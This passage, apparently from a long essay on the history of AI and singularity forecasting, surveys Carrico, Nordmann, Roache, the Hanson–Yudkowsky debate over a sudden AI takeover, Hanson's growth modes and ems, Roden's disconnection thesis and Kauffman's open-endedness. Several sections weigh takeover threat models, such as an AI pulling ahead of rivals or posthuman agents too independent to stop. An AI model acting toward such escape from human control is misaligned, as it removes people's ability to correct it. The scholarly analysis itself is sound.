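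### Effects on the present

Prisco told Carrico that his distant forecasts did not influence his views about healthcare or network security, because the timescales were so different. Carrico replied that believers in acceleration make remote outcomes seem close. He argued in Amor Mundi's *The Anti-Democratizing Politics of Superlativity* (2008) that they must give up their interest in open present-day problems before they can invest in an imagined outcome.

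As examples of the damage, he cited the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's complaint that programmers who looked forward to thinking machines wrote word processors that overrode their users, "correcting" things that weren't mistakes. He also cited disputes over whether public money for nanotechnology should go to existing work with tiny structures or to more extravagant ideas, such as Drexler's self-copying machines. Prisco responded that he hated automatic correction and always switched it off, although he expected real AI fairly soon.

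One man's settings are weak evidence, as are anecdotes about programmers. The nanotechnology case counts somewhat against Carrico, because Drexler's grand vision does not seem to have crowded out the ordinary work. The American government's programme, which began in 2000, spent its money overwhelmingly on materials, electronics and medicine, and Drexler complained that its leaders had shut out his ideas.

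Carrico's account of group identity is more convincing. If people build their friendships and identity around one predicted outcome, they are likely to take criticism of the forecast personally and to avoid questions that would upset the group. Prisco had in fact compared Carrico's hostility to homophobia, though he acknowledged that the degree of suffering was very different. The idea could be tested by watching what members do when a forecast fails, which Carrico didn't do.

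In 2005 the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles discussed Kurzweil's prediction that within about a century humans and intelligent machines would become indistinguishable and neither would have a permanent body. She thought the only sure thing about the future was that it would differ from what people imagined, and that predictions like Kurzweil's mainly change what people think a human being is now. Roboticists often describe a robot as a system that senses, thinks and acts. Hayles argued that when people imagine a merger with such machines, they start to see humans in the same terms and pay less attention to consciousness, to the body's part in thinking, and to how slowly evolved traits change.

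Unlike the "freezing" that Pickering feared, the effect Hayles describes would matter even if nobody ever built anything. Prisco's belief that he is the information in his brain is not a clear example, because he derives his forecast from that belief, whereas Hayles's argument requires forecasts to influence beliefs. Each could well influence the other, and showing how strongly would take evidence about what people believed before and after they encountered the predictions.

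### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) observes that ethicists were also letting imagined futures displace the present. He examines sentences that begin with a technology that might be possible and end with a problem that demands attention now. "If scientists could read thoughts with a brain scanner, people would need new privacy laws" is a harmless conditional. But once lawyers start planning those laws, they are treating the scanner as if it were on its way. Nordmann calls this foreshortening the conditional.

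His starkest example is ageing. If doctors could abolish it, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is already an accomplice to murder, however remote success may be. Nordmann regards ethical concern as a scarce resource, and he thinks ethicists waste it by debating incredible futures instead of technologies that are changing people's lives now.

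Nordmann also criticised a forecast about devices that let paralysed people spell words with brain signals. In 2002 patients could send 2 bits a minute, and about four years later they could send 40, or roughly five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that at a similar rate, the devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from steering a device by concentration to transmitting thoughts, since nobody knew whether a thought was the kind of thing that science could locate in one person's brain.

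The forecast turned out to be somewhat too early. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported an implant that let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute, which is a little under half the speed of ordinary conversation and roughly the speed the workshop had predicted. Nordmann's distinction about the signals also held up, because the implant detects her attempts to move the muscles of speech and does not read thoughts in general.

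Nordmann was also sceptical of the idea that humans have always used technology to surpass themselves. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had said that agriculture, plumbing and clothes were all attempts to transcend human nature. Nordmann answered that these inventions made the world easier for limited people to live in, while creating new dependencies, and that removing the limits would be a different project. He disagrees here with Carrico, whose view that all culture is prosthetic makes no such distinction. More's vaccine example is a difficult case for Nordmann, who counts vaccines as mere aids to limited bodies.

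Bostrom had written in 2006 that assuming AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050. Nordmann accused him of moving from "we can't be sure" to "both are equally likely", and compared this to creationists demanding equal time because biologists lack absolute proof. But Bostrom's conclusion requires only that the chance of human-level AI is too large to ignore, and his advice has held up well. In October 2026, Hassabis predicted that artificial general intelligence would arrive about twenty years before 2050.

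Nordmann preferred to treat such promises as people had treated global warming. They first asked whether the trend was real and then what could slow it down, and nobody called for a new ethics of life under water. He wanted ethicists to ask why anyone should accept a particular promise today instead of asking what the future will bring. This is very good advice for someone deciding whether to fund a laboratory, but it is less useful for a danger that people can reduce only by starting early, before the evidence is good.

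### Roache on unlikely futures

The philosopher Rebecca Roache made roughly this objection in 2008. She argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, they would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. She thought attention should go where it can do the most good, and that a sufficiently terrible outcome can deserve preparation even when it is very unlikely.

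For example, an ethics committee may have time for only one of two problems. One has a 90 percent chance of harming 1,000 people, so the expected number harmed is 900. The other has a 1 percent chance of harming a million, so the expected number is 10,000. If the committee would be equally effective on either problem, it should choose the less likely one.

Utilitarian had used similar reasoning on Carrico's blog in 2007. Another commenter quoted Bertrand Russell's principle that when a mistake would be disastrous, people should act only on what is probably true. Utilitarian replied that this would rule out most political campaigning and donations to cancer research, because one person's chance of changing the result might be about one in 100,000.

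The argument's weakness is that it depends on honest probabilities. If the true chance of the larger disaster is one in 100,000 rather than one in 100, the expected number harmed falls from 10,000 to 10, and the committee has chosen badly. Foreshortening a conditional makes this mistake easy because it makes a remote possibility feel close. Roache acknowledged Nordmann's worry about this but set it aside, saying that it was not by itself a compelling case against speculation. That is true, but the worry is a strong reason to state and defend the probability before multiplying by it.

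The committee must also be able to do something useful. In 2007 Utilitarian suggested that published research on the implications of AI might help later corporate or military projects to take safety seriously. Those projects now exist, so the early attention was well timed. In the same years, ethicists discussed how to reorganise the economy once molecular factories had made everything abundant, but that work has had no application so far.

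### The champions of AI after 2013

In his 2013 essay, Carrico wrote that AI's champions "have always only failed" in expecting it to arrive soon. This was a fair summary of the record, including Good's guess of 1978. Carrico also thought the whole approach was mistaken. He said the brain was more like a gland than a computer. He also said Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was no more likely to produce a superintelligence any time soon than a growing pile of sand.

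The evidence had already started to change. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained a neural network on two graphics cards made for video games and entered it in an image-recognition contest. It got about 15 percent of the images wrong, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. Neural networks were decades old, and the improvement came largely from more computing power and data. In 2016 a program beat one of the world's best Go players, and later systems learned to predict the shapes of proteins, hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. In May 2026 *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published an Oxford lecture on how to deal with the success of AI.

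Past failures are no longer a reason to doubt that AI will work. Carrico was right that transistors would not produce AI on their own, since people also had to invent training methods, collect data and raise money. But extra computing power contributed far more than his image of a pile of sand suggests. The missed dates for AI, like the repeatedly postponed dates for the singularity, were evidence against the predicted timing more than against the outcome.

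He also misjudged how far the ideas would spread. In Amor Mundi's *the funhouse mirror has two faces* (2013), he described transhumanism as the same tiny, marginal subculture it had been twenty or forty years earlier and advised readers to doubt reports of surging interest. By 2026, the heads of some of the world's most valuable companies were talking about superintelligence and the singularity. This makes his political worry more serious, because a forecast he found mainly in fan groups now guides people with enormous budgets.

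Some of those people share part of his criticism. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns against seeing practical technological goals in religious terms. He also thinks a science-fiction tone carries unstated assumptions about which future is desirable. But he treats the likelihood of the technologies as a separate question, and he expects powerful AI to be built.

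The futurist who blogs as dw2 (2025) keeps the religious comparison in *The Oligarch Control Problem*, predicting that AI can provide more than enough for everyone, in a life better than the paradises of philosophers and religions. Carrico would recognise this promise of superabundance, but had expected such forecasts to distract people from questions of power. In the same post, dw2 addresses those questions directly, warning that the few people who control the most advanced systems may be as great a danger as the systems themselves.

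## Historical patterns against specific mechanisms, 2008–2016

People who expected advanced AI also disagreed among themselves about how much to rely on history. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it in blog posts, which make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact. They disagreed most about whether a single AI might go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance at less than 1 percent, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be more than 10 percent.

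Hanson favoured the *outside view*, forecasting from the record of similar cases, while Yudkowsky relied on the *inside view*, forecasting from the mechanism of the particular case. Yudkowsky acknowledges in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that the outside view often works better in everyday planning. He cites a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. Asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had finished it one day before the deadline.

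In June 2008, Hanson applied this lesson to the singularity in *Outside View of Singularity*. He complained that most writers on the subject imagined in detail how it might happen and forgot how quickly errors accumulate in such reasoning.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. For most of that time, output roughly followed population because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. He found three long periods of steady growth, which he called modes, each far faster than the one before. He also included the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, although brain size does not measure output.

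| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

Hanson joined two modes using a formula from economics. If the old economy produces x and the new one produces y, the total is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, the two outputs add up. A larger a makes the change to the faster mode sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting a was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which grew alongside farming.

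The next doubling time comes from dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by an earlier speed-up. If the next mode is faster by the same factor as industry was, the economy will double every 2.3 weeks, or every 1.3 weeks if the factor matches farming's. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson gave a range of a week to a month. He also wrote that the economy was doubling every 15 years, which would give about three weeks to three months with the speed-ups he cites. The shorter range only makes sense with the 6.3-year figure, which is the model's estimate of industry's eventual doubling time, not an observed one.

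These results look more precise than they are. Hanson also tried adding up four modes, with an extra one between farming and industry. This fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, but the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. Using only data up to 1900, the four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, while his preferred version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. Fitted to all the data, his preferred version also implies that by 2020 the economy should have been doubling every twelve or thirteen years. It has grown by roughly 3 percent a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than twenty years.

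The date of the next mode is even less certain. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and seven times under farming. By 2008 it had doubled ten times under industry, so the next mode already seemed overdue. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the change will come around 2075. In the abstract of a later version of the 1998 paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

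Hanson points out that between 1950 and 2003 no single technology had much visible effect on world growth, despite enormous technical change. Someone who expects every new tool to make a modest difference will nearly always be right, but would have been badly wrong about farming and industry. Hanson thinks the next exception will have to affect the whole economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing cheaper, and manufacturing was less than a tenth of American output. Wages were about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could replace human workers are a much better candidate.

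### The case against a sudden takeover

Hanson also used past transitions to argue that no single AI would take over the world. He thought pioneers' advantages had shrunk with each transition. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, because its neighbours traded with it and could copy its methods.

Hanson's closest example from computing was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, years before almost anyone else had them. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never came close to dominating anything. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

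Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare a computer mouse to an AI that improves itself. In Hanson's summary, Yudkowsky argued that a machine could rewrite all its own code and redesign its hardware, while people can change themselves mostly just by thinking new thoughts. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not change their brains.

### Surface patterns and underlying causes

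Yudkowsky thought the right method depends on the problem. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they understood its parts precisely, so they did not need a record of earlier moon landings. A student estimating when she will finish an essay should look at when she finished the last few. But neither method works well when something has different causes from everything before it. In that case, he thought, people can at best reason about the causes and draw loose conclusions, and only where the evidence is very one-sided.

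Yudkowsky gave Moore's law as an example. Chips improved at a steady rate for decades, but human engineers designed them. If engineers could think a million times faster, chips ought to improve faster too, although he would not say by how much. Anyone who extends the old curve is assuming that the speed of the designers makes no difference.

His most dramatic example was the origin of life. For billions of years, long-lived stars passed nothing on to other stars, so nothing in the universe improved by building on earlier successes. Then a molecule appeared that could copy itself with occasional errors, and the better copiers spread. Trends in the history of stars would not have led an observer to expect animals.

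This is good evidence that trends can fail when the causes change, but much weaker evidence that reasoning about causes would have succeeded. Yudkowsky admits that he probably wouldn't have predicted squirrels either. He also found it hard to think of a historical case where the two methods had clearly disagreed, so there was no record of which had done better.

Hanson rejected the contrast between surface and depth. He said that all reasoning ignores some details, and which ones matter depends on the purpose. A hammer's colour, for example, is irrelevant to driving nails but important if the hammer is a wall decoration. He trusted ideas from the study of economic growth because thousands of researchers had tried them on many cases over decades, whereas few others had used the ideas about intelligence that Yudkowsky had worked out himself. According to MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN]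 Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson's rule was that people should avoid inventing ideas that apply only to distant things, and check that the ideas they use also work nearby.

Both men were less certain than their exchanges suggest. Hanson thought there was a 25–50% chance that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. A blogger at Econlib (2013) was more sceptical than either. He agreed with Hanson that superintelligence would arrive gradually if it arrived at all, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible, because he considered observation a better guide to the world than imagination.

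Yudkowsky's argument from causes is fairly convincing about the speed of progress, but it does not show who would benefit. If every laboratory had engineers who thought a million times faster, progress would be very fast, but no laboratory would necessarily be ahead. A takeover also requires the leader to pull away before its rivals can copy or buy what it has.

### One question, three reference classes

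To take the outside view, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, a group of past cases thought to resemble the new one. But every case belongs to many such groups, and their outcomes differ. In his 2008 dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, Yudkowsky has an imaginary Plato argue that waking follows sleep, so life must follow death. His opponent replies that a burned-out candle does not relight itself the next day. Each can accuse the other of ignoring the outside view, and finding more resemblances will not settle the dispute.

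The same thing happens with AI. Suppose engineers build machines that can do almost any mental work as well as people, and someone asks how ordinary people will fare over the next fifty years.

If the machines are new prostheses, the relevant precedents are writing, spectacles and Ihde's hearing aids. In that case, people will gain abilities, lose some old skills and complain about the upkeep. The machines will also surprise their designers, but people will remain in charge of them. "AI as Normal Technology" makes a broadly similar argument.

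The cases look different if the arrival of the machines is a shift in economic growth. The Industrial Revolution eventually made most people in the countries it reached much richer, but it ruined many hand-loom weavers first. The farming revolution fed far more people, though many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the hunters before them. Output will grow enormously, but how ordinary people fare will depend on whether they own any of the machines or can still sell their labour.

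The machines could also resemble a more capable species. Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Many large mammals died out after humans reached Australia and the Americas, although the climate may have contributed. Chickens have become extremely numerous, but only because people eat them. On this comparison, the fate of ordinary people depends mainly on what the machines want and whether they need us.

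Three people can study history carefully and one will recommend a training course, another a share portfolio and a third an emergency ban, because the lessons they draw depend on which history they chose.

The choice of historical comparison can easily be parochial. Ihde, who had spent much of his career studying instruments, thought of prostheses. Hanson drew on the economics of growth and saw growth modes. Yudkowsky, who worked on AI and thought in terms of searching for better designs, compared self-improving AI to the origin of life. Each relied on the part of the past he knew best. A critic who says that history counts against endpoint forecasts has made a similar choice, usually of ordinary tools, and the choice is no less parochial because the evidence goes back a long way.

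Some reference classes are badly chosen. A commenter called "taw" dismissed the singularity by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which supposedly had a success rate of zero. But a prediction in 1700 that machines would transform how nearly everyone lived would have belonged in the same class, and it would have been right. The record of predictions of human extinction contains only failures, partly because nobody would be left to record a success.

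### What could justify a choice

The students' past essays are a good reference class because there are many of them, they are as similar to each other as they are to the next one, and the same habits probably caused the delay each time. Yudkowsky had set a similar standard in 2005, writing in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that a genuine outside view means finding out what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing, not selecting analogies to support an argument.

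Hanson's growth modes don't meet this standard. Brian Holtz, commenting on a later model of the same kind, objected that it was based on just two transitions in human history. Ege Erdil, defending the model, answered that nobody can assume the present growth rate will last forever either, so a forecaster needs some model. That is true, but it only justifies using a weak model cautiously. Separate modes may not even exist. *A note on historical economic growth* (2021) points out that continuous acceleration could also explain why modern growth is so much faster than earlier growth. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues more modestly from the same history that, because growth has sped up greatly before for reasons nobody fully understands, people should allow some chance that it will do so again.

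When there is no large set of similar cases, the best reason for choosing a particular class of past cases is that the cause of their results is still present. People remain in charge of their spectacles because spectacles have no goals and do nothing on their own. The same is true of a spelling checker. It is much less true of a program that runs a company for weeks without supervision, so the record of prostheses is a poor guide to whether people will control such a program. That record may still be a good guide to whether people will lose skills by relying on the program. The species comparison is also imperfect, because nobody designed modern humans to benefit Neanderthals or tested them first.

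But as Yudkowsky pointed out, checking causes in this way means taking the inside view. The outside view can't replace it when the choice of reference class is itself in dispute. Hanson largely accepted this in a 2010 comment, saying that the two views form a continuum and that the question is how well grounded the ideas behind each one are.

A forecaster can also use several classes at once. Suppose the chance that most people end up worse off is 10 percent if AI is like a prosthesis, 30 percent if it is like a growth shift, and 70 percent if it is like a new species. Someone who weights these classes at 50, 30 and 20 percent gets an overall chance of 28 percent. Moving 20 points of weight from prostheses to species raises the overall chance to 40 percent. Averaging makes each person's assumptions visible, though it doesn't remove the disagreement.

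People who say they are taking the outside view often leave those assumptions out. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, complained that the term covered far too many methods. Besides reference classes, people used it for extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. His lists of outside views and inside views both included one well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive.

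Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, objected that people were borrowing the authority of reference classes, which research supports, for methods that research had not tested in the same way. "The outside view says it's unlikely" might refer to a large set of data or to a feeling that the idea was strange. He did not oppose any of these methods, but he wanted people to name the one they were using. One reader replied that people also misuse the word "truth", and nobody proposes giving it up. Another found the broad distinction between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms useful. Both replies are reasonable, but it still matters what the pattern consists of and how many cases it has.

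### The Age of Em

In 2016, despite his earlier warning about reasoning from details, Hanson published *The Age of Em*, a detailed book about one imagined future. It assumes that engineers learn to make uploads, which he calls "ems", short for emulations, before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. He works out where ems would live, how fast they would think, what they would earn, and how they would choose friends and partners.

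Hanson defended this as ordinary social science applied to an unusual case. Economists regularly work out the effects of taxes that nobody has introduced, and he saw no reason they couldn't do the same for a technology that nobody has built. Few of the many people who say the consequences of a disruptive technology are unknowable have tried to work them out. He gave his analysis at least a 10 percent chance of being useful, and at least a 30 percent chance if his main assumptions held. In Popper's terms the book is a conditional prediction, although Hanson also thought the condition fairly likely.

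The method is easiest to follow in the 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article, an early version of the argument:

1. The first em might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands.
2. Owners could make new workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, and the cost of each worker would fall with the price of computing.
3. The economy would grow very fast, but the number of ems would grow even faster, so wages would fall to what it costs to run an em.
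4. Humans could not live on such wages. Those who owned property or shares could still live comfortably, because the value of these would grow about as fast as the economy.
5. Investors would copy only the most productive minds, so most ems might be copies of a few very docile people.

The method is attractive because each step follows fairly naturally from the one before. Hanson also doesn't have to predict how intelligent machines will become, since ems only need to match the people they were copied from.

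The main criticism is that Hanson's forecast depends so heavily on its first assumption, that ems will arrive before any other kind of AI. If another kind arrives first, most of the detail describes a world that will never exist. Yudkowsky already thought in 2008 that programmers would probably build AI before anyone could scan and emulate a brain. A related objection is that people who could run a brain on a computer would soon start altering it, so ems might not stay human enough for Hanson's social science to apply for long.

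So far the critics have been right about the order of events. By December 2026 nobody had emulated a human brain. Scientists had mapped all the connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain. AI had advanced instead through neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. In 2008 both men had listed hand-written code and brain emulation as the feasible routes to machine intelligence, but these networks don't fit either description well.

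Some of Hanson's conclusions hold up better than his assumption because they depend only on machines being cheap to copy. He expected owners to train a few machines intensively and then make many copies of the best, which is close to how AI companies now work. His concern about wages also applies to any machine that can do most jobs for less than it costs a human to live. His predictions that ems would have friendships, love affairs and gossip depend on ems being copies of people, and there is no comparable reason to expect the same of a trained network.

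## Stronger accounts of open-endedness, 2012–2024

Hanson could describe the lives of ems because he assumed they would be copies of people. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden (2013) argues that we can say very little about descendants who might not resemble people at all until those descendants exist. He makes the case more carefully than Vinge did with his image of a wall across the future. Around the same time, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues, and later a group at Google DeepMind, tried to state exactly what makes a process open-ended.

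### The wide human

Roden starts from the claim that descendants of present-day humans could cease to be human because of a history of technical alteration. This is weaker than an endpoint forecast because it includes no date and no prediction that the change will happen. It also doesn't imply that the change would be an improvement. Bostrom had defined posthuman beings by capacities far above the human maximum, such as a much longer healthy life. Roden objects that a descendant might gain some powers and lose others. He imagines beings who share thoughts directly, in a rich, wordless form. They might stop using language, and eventually stop having beliefs that a sentence can express, such as the belief that snow is white. It would be hard to say whether this was an enhancement.

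The descendants could be artificial intelligences, uploads or synthetic organisms, so Roden needs an ancestor broader than the human species. He calls it the *wide human*, meaning people together with the tools, institutions, languages and domestic animals that they depend on and that depend on them. It includes toothbrushes and mobile phones. This system has already changed human bodies. After people took up dairy farming, genes for digesting milk in adulthood spread among their descendants, though no farmer had planned this. So far, Roden's account resembles Carrico's and Ihde's accounts of prostheses.

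Something is posthuman, on Roden's definition, if technical alteration has led it to leave the wide human, or if it descends from something that left in this way. To leave, it must be able to keep itself going and reproduce without the human network. He calls the break a *disconnection*. A few cases show what the definition covers:

- A pet pig that escapes into the woods lives independently, but it got there through a hole in the fence. No technical alteration made the difference, so it is not posthuman.
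- An AI that outperforms every scientist, but runs in a data centre that people power and repair, is superintelligent and still wide human. The leading AI systems of December 2026 also belong to the wide human, since people still build and maintain the machinery they run on.
- A colony of robots that mines its own metal, builds its own replacements and sets its own goals is posthuman, even if the robots are less clever than people.

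So forecasts of superintelligence and of posthumans, in this sense, can each come true without the other. The definition also avoids much parochialism, because it doesn't assume that posthumans will be rational, immortal or anything else that people currently admire or fear.

One drawback is that the boundary is hard to find. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) restricts disconnection to agents, so that a discarded phone doesn't count as posthuman merely because nobody uses it. But Roden also imagines an agent that can rebuild any part of itself at will. People might not be able to understand it in terms of beliefs and desires, or even recognise it as an agent. He concludes that there are no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred. This seems too pessimistic about the robot colony, which people would probably notice. For the stranger cases, though, it means that nobody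 could judge whether a forecast of posthumans was right or wrong.

Critics who reason from the history of tools also face a difficulty. Roden observes that the wide human has been through revolutions, such as the change from hunting to settled life, but that no part of it has ever been altered to function outside it. Every prosthesis so far has therefore stayed inside the wide human. Critics who infer that future tools will stay inside it too are extending a trend, which Popper warned the historicists about.

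### The posthuman impasse

Current work in computing or biotechnology might help create posthumans, and the results could be wonderful or disastrous. Roden thinks people therefore have a duty to evaluate the prospect. But posthumans may be too different for anyone to evaluate beforehand, and ignoring them would be irresponsible. He calls this the posthuman impasse. One of his illustrations is Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too fast for any conscious mind to keep up and grind inhabited planets into raw material. Stross can decide that this outcome is bad, but people who met real posthumans might find them much harder to judge.

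Roden expects the important features of a disconnection to be emergent, meaning that nobody could work them out from the starting point without letting the process run. Even the feasibility of a technology is often uncertain until somebody builds a working prototype, as with controlled nuclear fusion. He compares today's forecasters to those of the nineteenth century, who could not have foreseen that the formal languages of the logicians George Boole and Gottlob Frege would lead to computer programming. But he thinks people might come to understand posthumans by studying them once they existed, perhaps with the help of intermediate beings who understood both sides.

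He concludes from this that people have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them, because they have an interest in evaluating posthumans and can do so only when posthumans exist.

People want the evaluation mainly to decide whether to make posthumans, but once they have made them, that decision is already settled. Suppose a certain kind of posthuman is equally likely to be worth 100 or minus 100 on some scale. If nobody can undo the step, creating one has an expected value of zero, and people learn its value too late to act on it. If people can make one in isolation and stop when it turns out badly, they gain 100 half the time and lose nothing the other half, so the expected value is 50. That gain comes entirely from being able to stop, but a posthuman, by Roden's definition, no longer needs people, which would make it difficult to stop.

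Roden considers an objection based on the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to do something potentially harmful. He replies that the strictest version would forbid almost every decision about technology, including the decision to give one up. A more reasonable version requires some evidence of harm, and he thinks this evidence won't be available until a technology is on the verge of producing a disconnection. So he considers seeking posthumans compatible with reasonable caution.

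He is right about the strictest version. The rest of the reply supports going no further than the verge, where people can still turn back. They could also learn from partial cases, since Roden himself says disconnection may come by degrees. If robots ran a fenced-off factory for a year without help, their behaviour would be evidence about what they might do outside the fence.

By 2018 Roden was arguing instead that people can't deliberate about becoming posthuman without pre-empting the result, because the change would alter who takes part in the deliberation. This describes the impasse better than his earlier version did, since it doesn't recommend that anyone go ahead. Parents face a mild form of the problem when they decide whether to have a child, whom they can't consult. But they can ask other parents, while the first people to consider becoming posthuman would have nobody with experience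 to ask.

### A history without its main character

The theorist of history Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, who thinks historians need some idea of the future, finds a similar problem in history itself. In *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*, he distinguishes a change in the condition of a subject from a change *of* the subject. When a poor country becomes rich, its condition changes, but it's still the same country. If posthumans replaced humans, the subject itself would change.

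Simon (2018) argues in *The story of humanity and the challenge of posthumanity* that philosophers since the Enlightenment had told history as the development of one main character, humanity. Condorcet thought human faculties could improve without limit, and Hegel described a gradual discovery that all human beings are free. Later critics, especially in postcolonial and gender studies, objected that this universal "humanity" left many people out. They broke the story into smaller ones, but the characters were still human. Simon sees posthumanity as a challenge to the possibility of historical narrative itself, because it would remove the human character that such narratives have relied on.

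If he is right, that weakens the critics' position at least as much as the forecasters'. Ihde's lessons about hearing aids and artificial hips concern people who use devices, so they wouldn't apply if nobody were left to use any.

But Simon's argument is about what Western societies now expect from nuclear war, climate change and technology, and he says it doesn't matter to him whether any of it will happen. Many early Christians expected the world to end in their own lifetimes, and this was not evidence that it would. We may likewise learn a lot about people from their shared expectation of unprecedented change without learning anything about the change itself.

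Whether something is unprecedented also depends on how people describe it. The atomic bomb was unprecedented as an explosion, but it had plenty of precedents as a weapon that one state built because it feared another would build it first. Someone who knew those precedents could have expected an arms race. Stories also don't always need a single lasting subject. Palaeontologists, for example, explain how some dinosaurs gave rise to birds without assuming one.

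Simon's point holds best for what posthumans would do once they were in charge. Until then, the people involved would be engineers, investors and officials, and there is a long record of how such people behave.

### Uses that nobody can list

Kauffman's version of open-endedness comes from biology. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) compare evolution with physics. A physicist studying billiard balls can state in advance every position and speed they might have, and the laws of motion then determine their path through these possibilities. In evolution, the possibilities themselves keep changing. On their account, the swim bladder evolved after water got into the lungs of some fish, and a sac holding both air and water helped them float at a steady depth. A worm or a bacterium could then evolve to live only in swim bladders,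 which had not been possible before. They conclude that we don't know what will happen in evolution, and "we do not even know what 'can' happen."

Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, extend the argument to technology. A screwdriver can drive screws, open a tin of paint or wedge a door shut. Its owner can tie it to a stick to spear fish, then rent out the spear for 5 percent of the catch. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

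1. The number of uses is indefinite, because it depends on what else exists. Nobody could have short-circuited an electrical connection with a screwdriver in 1265.
2. The uses have no natural order, so nobody can work through them from each one to the next.
3. Nobody can deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a heavy paperweight doesn't tell anyone that its corners can crack coconuts.
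4. So no procedure can list all the uses, and nobody can assign probabilities to them.

Kauffman (2019), in *Innovation and The Evolution of the Economic Web*, contrasts the economy with tossing a coin a thousand times. Nobody knows how the tosses will turn out, but the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences are known, so anyone can calculate the chance of getting 540 heads. There is no such list of possibilities for the economy. Kauffman tells of a man in Tokyo with a tiny apartment, a new baby and too many books. When the iPhone came out, the man used it to copy his books, then sold them. He then did the same for other families for a share of the proceeds. A list of uses for the iPhone made beforehand would probably have left this one out.

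Ihde had already said that tools have no single use. Kauffman adds that a list of uses can never be finished, because each new thing gives old things new uses.

The claim about probabilities goes too far. A forecaster can complete any list of possibilities by adding "something not on this list", then estimate the chance of that entry from experience. If 30 of a company's last 50 products sold mainly for uses that nobody had planned, 60 percent is a sensible first estimate of the chance that the next one will too, even though the company can't tell what the use will be. Assessors can also make the list longer. *Anticipating Surprises by Expanding a Risk Assessment's Possibility Space Into the Unknown* describes a method that starts from a known possibility and varies it in small steps, so that nobody has to imagine a distant danger all at once.

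Kauffman and Roli also conclude that no mathematics based on set theory can model how new uses arise, because the uses don't form a proper set. But uses that can't be listed could still form a set. Mathematicians can define the set of all computer programs that run forever, for example, although no procedure can list its members. *A third transition in science?*, a sequel, expresses doubt that the claim has a formal proof, since the proof would seem to need the set theory that the paper rejects.

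The boldest version is about machines. According to *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), no algorithm can in general find a new use for a screwdriver. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, infer that AI research can't achieve true artificial general intelligence within its present algorithmic framework, because only organisms can exploit new uses. But a procedure that can't list everything may still find something new. No algorithm can list all the truths of arithmetic, yet AI systems have proved theorems that no human had proved. Finding odd uses for objects is now an ordinary exercise for language models. The instructions in *CreativityBench* (2026), a test of repurposing tools, call for six uses of one part of an object, one for normal conditions and five for different levels of emergency, and the situations in which each would fail. Such uses may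 not be new to the world, but they go beyond what the part was made for.

Roli and colleagues also argued that AI systems lack a history built into their internal organisation. A forum post, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, replies that a language model's weights, shaped by training, are such a history. That seems a fair answer. It is also odd that Roli and colleagues are so confident about what a technology will never do, since they think nobody can know what is possible.

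### Growth by combination

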